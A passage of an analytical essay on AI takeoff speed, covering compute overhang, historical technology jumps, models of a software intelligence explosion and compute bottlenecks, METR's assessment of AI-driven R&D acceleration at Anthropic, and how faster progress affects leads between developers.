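Some firms probably already have the necessary compute. If the compute a dollar buys has grown 1.4-fold a year from the 2021 hardware price that Gundlach and colleagues used, Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would buy about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, which is under 2% of that amount. By this rough estimate, it could probably afford a run of 10^27 FLOP.

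Most of that compute is used to serve users and run experiments, which reduces the overhang but doesn't remove it. If the firm in the example could free only a tenth of its chips, it would have 10^26 FLOP for training and an overhang of 100. Moving more chips away from paying customers would reduce its revenue, but a clearly better model would be a good reason to accept the loss. The firm would probably give the method only a small share of its chips until it had evidence that the method worked.

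The chips also have to suit the new method. Current hardware is designed around the arithmetic of today's neural networks, and a very different algorithm might run poorly on it. Memory could also be a problem. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If a model needed one single-byte parameter per synapse, it would take up 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This would rule out Byrnes's gaming card but would be no obstacle for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips. A jump caused by overhang is therefore more plausible at a large firm than for an individual working at home.

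### What past technologies did

Sudden jumps happen in technology, but not often. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, looked for them in 38 measures of progress, such as bridge length and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. Twelve of the measures, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of more than 100 years. The researchers mostly chose trends where they already suspected a jump, so the true rate among similar technologies is probably lower.

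Neither of the AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years' progress. The trends were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition around AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the deep-learning boom. The two years of progress from o1 would not count as a jump by that standard either. AI Impacts found large jumps in none of the six measures it classed as proxies for product performance, but in 11 of the 16 it classed as product features. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, though six is a small sample.

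*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes why some of the jumps occurred. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but they could not speed up Atlantic crossings until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they reached that range in 1919, they immediately crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. A new AI method could likewise improve for years in small experiments and affect the frontier only once it overtook language models. People who followed those experiments would get more warning than people who watched only the best models.

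Nuclear weapons fit the overhang argument more closely. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. By the time scientists recognised that such weapons were possible, building them was already worth an enormous effort, so governments could spend heavily as soon as they knew what to build.

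The best parallel for a ceiling is superconductivity, in which a material loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new class of material that superconducted at around that limit, and the next year another material in the class worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature then rose about 14 times as fast each year as it had before. A weaker version did come first, as Christiano would predict, but only a year before the jump.

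### When a ceiling makes progress more abrupt

A long stall can create an overhang even if the new method is no more efficient than the old one. Suppose advanced AI needs 1,000 times the compute at which known methods stall. If those methods had kept working and compute had grown fourfold a year, AI would have improved steadily and reached that level in five years. Now suppose the methods stall, compute keeps growing at the same rate, and researchers find the new method after five years. The thousandfold increase in compute is already available, so one 100-day training run produces advanced AI. It arrives only about three months later than it would have without a ceiling, but nearly all of the improvement comes in those three months.

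If investors lost interest during the stall, compute might grow too slowly to allow a sudden jump. At 1.4 times a year, it would have grown only about fivefold by the time the new method appeared. Even if growth then returned to fourfold a year, the rest of the increase would take almost four more years, and AI would improve gradually over that time.

Abrupt progress after a ceiling therefore depends on companies continuing to buy chips after their models stop improving. The new method must also run well on those chips, be cheap to run from early on, and not need anything that takes years to collect, such as experience of the physical world. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, but learning from slow real-world experiments would take longer, however many chips were available.

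In December 2026, a stall in language model progress is the condition for a sudden jump that is furthest from being met. Models are improving quickly, so a new method would have to catch up while they kept advancing, and developers would probably combine it with what they already have. If scores did go flat, forecasters would need to watch spending on data centres before concluding that takeoff would be slow.

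## Whether AI research can speed itself up when compute cannot

Progress could speed up without extra chips if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI can do the whole job of a remote research employee and that the supply of hardware then stops growing. If progress still keeps accelerating, they call it a software intelligence explosion, where "software" means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model.

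### The feedback loop

Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, and these researchers improve the software further. Eth and Davidson expect that a developer could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so research would be much faster from the start. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy improvements first.

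The number r compares these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once. If r is 1.4, doubling cumulative effort makes software 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as efficient, so the same chips do 2.6 times as much research each month. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much research as the last, but at the new pace it takes only 2/2^1.4, or about 76%, of the time.

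If r is 0.8, software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Growth therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1. With A for software efficiency and R for cumulative research effort, the model is:

A ∝ R^r and dR/dt ∝ A, so dR/dt ∝ R^r

At 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Above 1, the equation reaches infinity on a finite date, so some limit outside the model must stop the growth before then.

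To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. They estimate that the software efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, midway between estimates for training and for running the models. r is above 1 if research effort takes longer than six months to double, and 1.4 if it takes 8.4 months. They find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

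The pace of algorithmic progress varies a lot between fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every 4 months in Go. In a broad survey of computer algorithms, nearly half the types examined had hardly improved on very large problems. If language models stalled and a very different kind of AI replaced them, its r could be well above or below theirs.

An r above 1 does not determine how far the explosion would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to his work with Eth, Davidson guesses a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. If better software has supplied half of recent progress, it would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to deliver three years of progress in one year by itself.

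All this assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when better software has two separate effects. It lets each chip do more research, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on some of them cannot make up for delays on the rest. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many AI systems do the rest.

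If there is a ceiling on what known methods can do, developers might keep making models cheaper to run, and so have more automated researchers every month, without those researchers getting any better at the tasks that have always needed people.

### Why experiments could hold it back

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Denain and Wu describe how companies even train some models they never release. In Greenblatt's simple model of research, the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If experiment compute is fixed, ten times the labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55).

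The fixed supply of compute also weakens the feedback loop. With an r of 1.4, doubling cumulative effort provides 2.6 times as much automated labour, but research goes only 2.6^0.55, or 1.7, times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes 17% longer than the last. In effect, r falls from 1.4 to 1.4 × 0.55 = 0.77, and progress slows down. Progress would accelerate only if the original r were above 1.8.

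The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement in software, or about ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took one month.

| Case | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1.4, labour is the only input | 5 days | 4.8 months |
| r = 1, labour is the only input | 1 month | 10 months |
| r = 1.4, experiment compute fixed | 2.8 months | 17.6 months |

Even the slowest case starts with one doubling a month, which is six times the pace that Eth and Davidson estimate for the past. A slowing loop could therefore still produce a great deal of progress in its first year.

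Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of experiments a cluster can run, both inputs grow together and r returns to 1.4. This argument holds as long as small experiments remain informative. Suppose researchers can trust a result only when the test uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run. If the chips are fixed and the largest run stays the same size, researchers can never run more of these tests at once, however efficient the software becomes.

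*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, gives conflicting estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could keep accelerating progress with the chips they had. When Whitfill and Wu account for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI models, σ is near zero, and extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

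Greenblatt's formula sits between these results, with a σ of 1. A more general version of it shows how much σ matters:

progress = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The next table keeps compute fixed and sets both inputs to 1 at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 6 times | No limit |
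| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| Near 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu had limited data, especially on research compute and wages, and they call their work a first estimate. They hope to run randomised trials to measure σ directly. More than a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still described the evidence on compute as mixed, because nobody had established whether experiments need to grow with frontier models. It expressed more confidence that diminishing returns alone would not prevent an explosion.

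A shortage of chips can also slow the loop outside experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers need chips to run the automated researchers and to train the next model. Training also takes time. If each generation takes three months to train, developers get better automated researchers only four times a year. Eth and Davidson expect developers to shorten training runs as methods become more efficient. But a developer that uses a twofold efficiency gain to halve training time cannot use the same gain to train a better model.

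### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence about whether AI research had begun to speed itself up. Anthropic then gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to its internal data, and METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They received scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic denied a few requests for data.

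Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of progress at the earlier pace per year. The data included three unreleased models that had finished training since July. An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but that it would not be surprising if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

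METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

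The speedup began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits this explanation. One Anthropic researcher said the company had found some promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude".

Staff who used the best internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes a September report in which the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of the year. People still supervised that work.

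METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, data, training compute and experiment compute. It found nothing likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the investigation, so it had little confidence in this finding.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even before it was redacted, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, which METR itself considers far from ideal.

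Ord raises the best objection to the 1.9 speedup. Mythos, one of the Anthropic models in the data, came from a much larger training run, which would normally bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets a speedup of only 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. This is true, but it means outsiders can examine only the weaker part of METR's evidence.

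METR listed other reasons for doubt. The AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison. Its speedup is smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. But the index may also understate some gains. For example, AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI systems have started to solve famous open problems.

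Anthropic's safety policy sets two years of progress in one as a threshold for stronger precautions, and its public risk report in August put the speedup below that. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's private figures put the speedup at 1.97, and that the company has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

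### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have increased the researchers' output by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Overall progress comes from training compute as well as from methods, and the growth of training compute had not accelerated. Methods therefore had to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. With the growth rates used earlier for timelines, fourfold a year for compute and sixfold for methods, the figure is:

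2 + ln 4 / ln 6 = 2.8 times

Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so labour has to increase by the square of the acceleration in methods. She widens her range for the acceleration to between 2 and 3 times, which would require 4 to 9 times the labour.

She then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the number of human staff is growing no faster than before, so AI has to provide more and more help just to sustain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the gain in labour must be about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes.

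Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR gave those reports little weight and her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated coding agents' effect on researchers' output from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

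Before METR's report, Greenblatt had thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he defined such a gain as one where Anthropic would value its AI as highly as having all its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour without AI. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He has since said he was seriously wrong.

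Tadepalli agrees that Anthropic sped up but thinks this line of reasoning overlooks experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company gives them more chips. Suppose that labour and experiment compute both increase by the same factor, K. Greenblatt's formula then gives:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of that increase and experiment compute 45%. If these inputs together produced the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, labour accounts for 44% of the total acceleration (0.55 × 80%) and experiment compute for 36%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that finding did not cover chips used for experiments.

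The required gain in labour falls too. The table uses the same growth rates as before and leaves out Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speedup | Speedup in methods | Labour gain needed if experiment compute stays on trend | Labour gain needed if both increase together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times (METR) | 2.8 times | 6.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.4 times (Ord) | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |

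The public evidence does not rule out either end of the range, from a helpful assistant to a very different kind of research organisation. The most useful figure would be the growth rate of Anthropic's experiment compute since October 2025. Tadepalli's argument works in full only if that compute has grown faster than its old trend, by the same factor as AI's boost to labour. Anthropic could have bought more chips or taken them from other uses, but both get expensive when customers also want them.

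METR's and Tadepalli's shares also measure slightly different things. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made the researchers more productive, AI caused the speedup from those chips, but that speedup would not have happened if chips had been unavailable. In the first row of the table, a labour gain of 2.8 times without the extra experiment compute would have made overall progress about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli's split is therefore the better guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing. This split is also why he favours rules that limit compute for research.

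METR's findings do not show whether r is above 1, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period and a large one-off increase in labour can double the pace of progress for a while even if r is well below 1. Progress that kept accelerating while experiment compute stayed flat would be clearer evidence that r is above 1.

### How much of the research AI can do

The Indian Express reports that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. A person with a good idea can have Claude write the code and run the experiments, so research can go much faster even if Claude rarely comes up with the idea.

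An intelligence explosion depends on AI doing all of the research itself, including finding new methods. Finding new methods would matter most at a scaling ceiling, because known methods would no longer help. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role at Anthropic, but a speedup from AI assistance is weak evidence that AI is ready to work without people.

AI could also get more out of limited compute by choosing better experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, using a fixed supply of compute twice as efficiently has the same effect as doubling the supply, so research goes 2^0.45, or about 1.4, times as fast. A 16-fold gain in efficiency would make research about 3.5 times as fast, as would a tenfold increase in labour. If labour cannot replace compute at all, choosing better experiments becomes even more valuable, because progress is then proportional to how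 efficiently researchers use compute.

It is unclear how much choosing experiments better would help with the largest ones. A good researcher can skip a pointless test, but if a method's value appears only at large scale, somebody still has to run a large test. The gains also stop once every experiment is well chosen.

AI may be improving more slowly at ordinary work inside AI companies than the benchmarks or Anthropic's scores suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff gave to AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so its acceleration could be real but apply mainly to tidy tasks. AI research also includes many untidy tasks, so even if AI did the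 coding quickly, the pace of research would still depend on how fast people did the rest.

### What acceleration does to a lead

A six-month lead means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap is 7 points. If the pace doubles and both firms still follow the same path six months apart, the gap grows to 14 points.

The feedback loop can make the effect much larger. The next table shows how many times as efficient the leader's software is as the follower's when two firms with equal resources enter the loop two months apart. It uses the same three cases as the earlier table.

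| Case | Advantage when the follower starts | Advantage when the leader completes a thousandfold improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1.4, labour is the only input | 4.8 times | 89 times |
| r = 1, labour is the only input | 4 times | 4 times |
| r = 1.4, experiment compute fixed | 3.7 times | 1.6 times |

The leader pulls further ahead of the follower if each doubling takes less time than the last, but if each takes more time, the leader slows down first and the follower narrows the gap. A bottleneck on experiments would therefore weaken a lead in methods as well as slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

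A widening gap may not last. If software can improve at most a thousandfold, the follower in the first row reaches that limit two months after the leader, and the 89-fold advantage disappears. Such a lead matters most if the leader can use those two months to do something the follower cannot undo, such as using its better AI to win contracts or build a lasting military advantage.

Automation also makes compute a bigger advantage in research. Greenblatt's formula gives a firm with 16 times its rival's experiment compute a 3.5-fold advantage if both have equal labour. Once the researchers are AI systems that run on chips, the firm with more compute also has 16 times as much labour, and under the formula it progresses 16 times as fast. The real advantage would be smaller to the extent that the extra researchers duplicated one another's work. A ceiling on training returns could then leave firms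 with few chips further behind in the search for new methods than they are today.

Leaks limit how far the leader can get ahead. A follower that can copy everything the leader does after a delay is never further behind than that delay, but the size of the gap also depends on the pace:

capability gap = leader's yearly progress × delay in years

IFP estimated that Chinese developers trail American ones by 6.5 months once distillation is taken into account. At 14 points a year, that delay amounts to a gap of 7.6 points. If the pace doubles, the same delay produces a gap of 15 points, and Chinese developers would have to halve the delay to 3.25 months to keep the gap at 7.6. Leakage therefore cancels the effect of acceleration only if copying speeds up as much as research does.

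AI research may well speed itself up to some extent even when more compute cannot. Reproducing a rival's method is itself research, and AI can help with it. Followers can also pay to use the leader's released models as research assistants, as long as the leader allows it. A single hint from a rival's staff could save automated researchers many experiments.

But followers can't distil or rent a model that its developer keeps to itself. The three unreleased models in METR's data were better than any Anthropic had sold, and Anthropic's researchers were already using some of its internal models to build the next ones. If progress accelerates, delaying a release by a few months gives the company a larger head start than it used to. The company could also delay longer if it didn't need revenue from its newest model to pay for chips.
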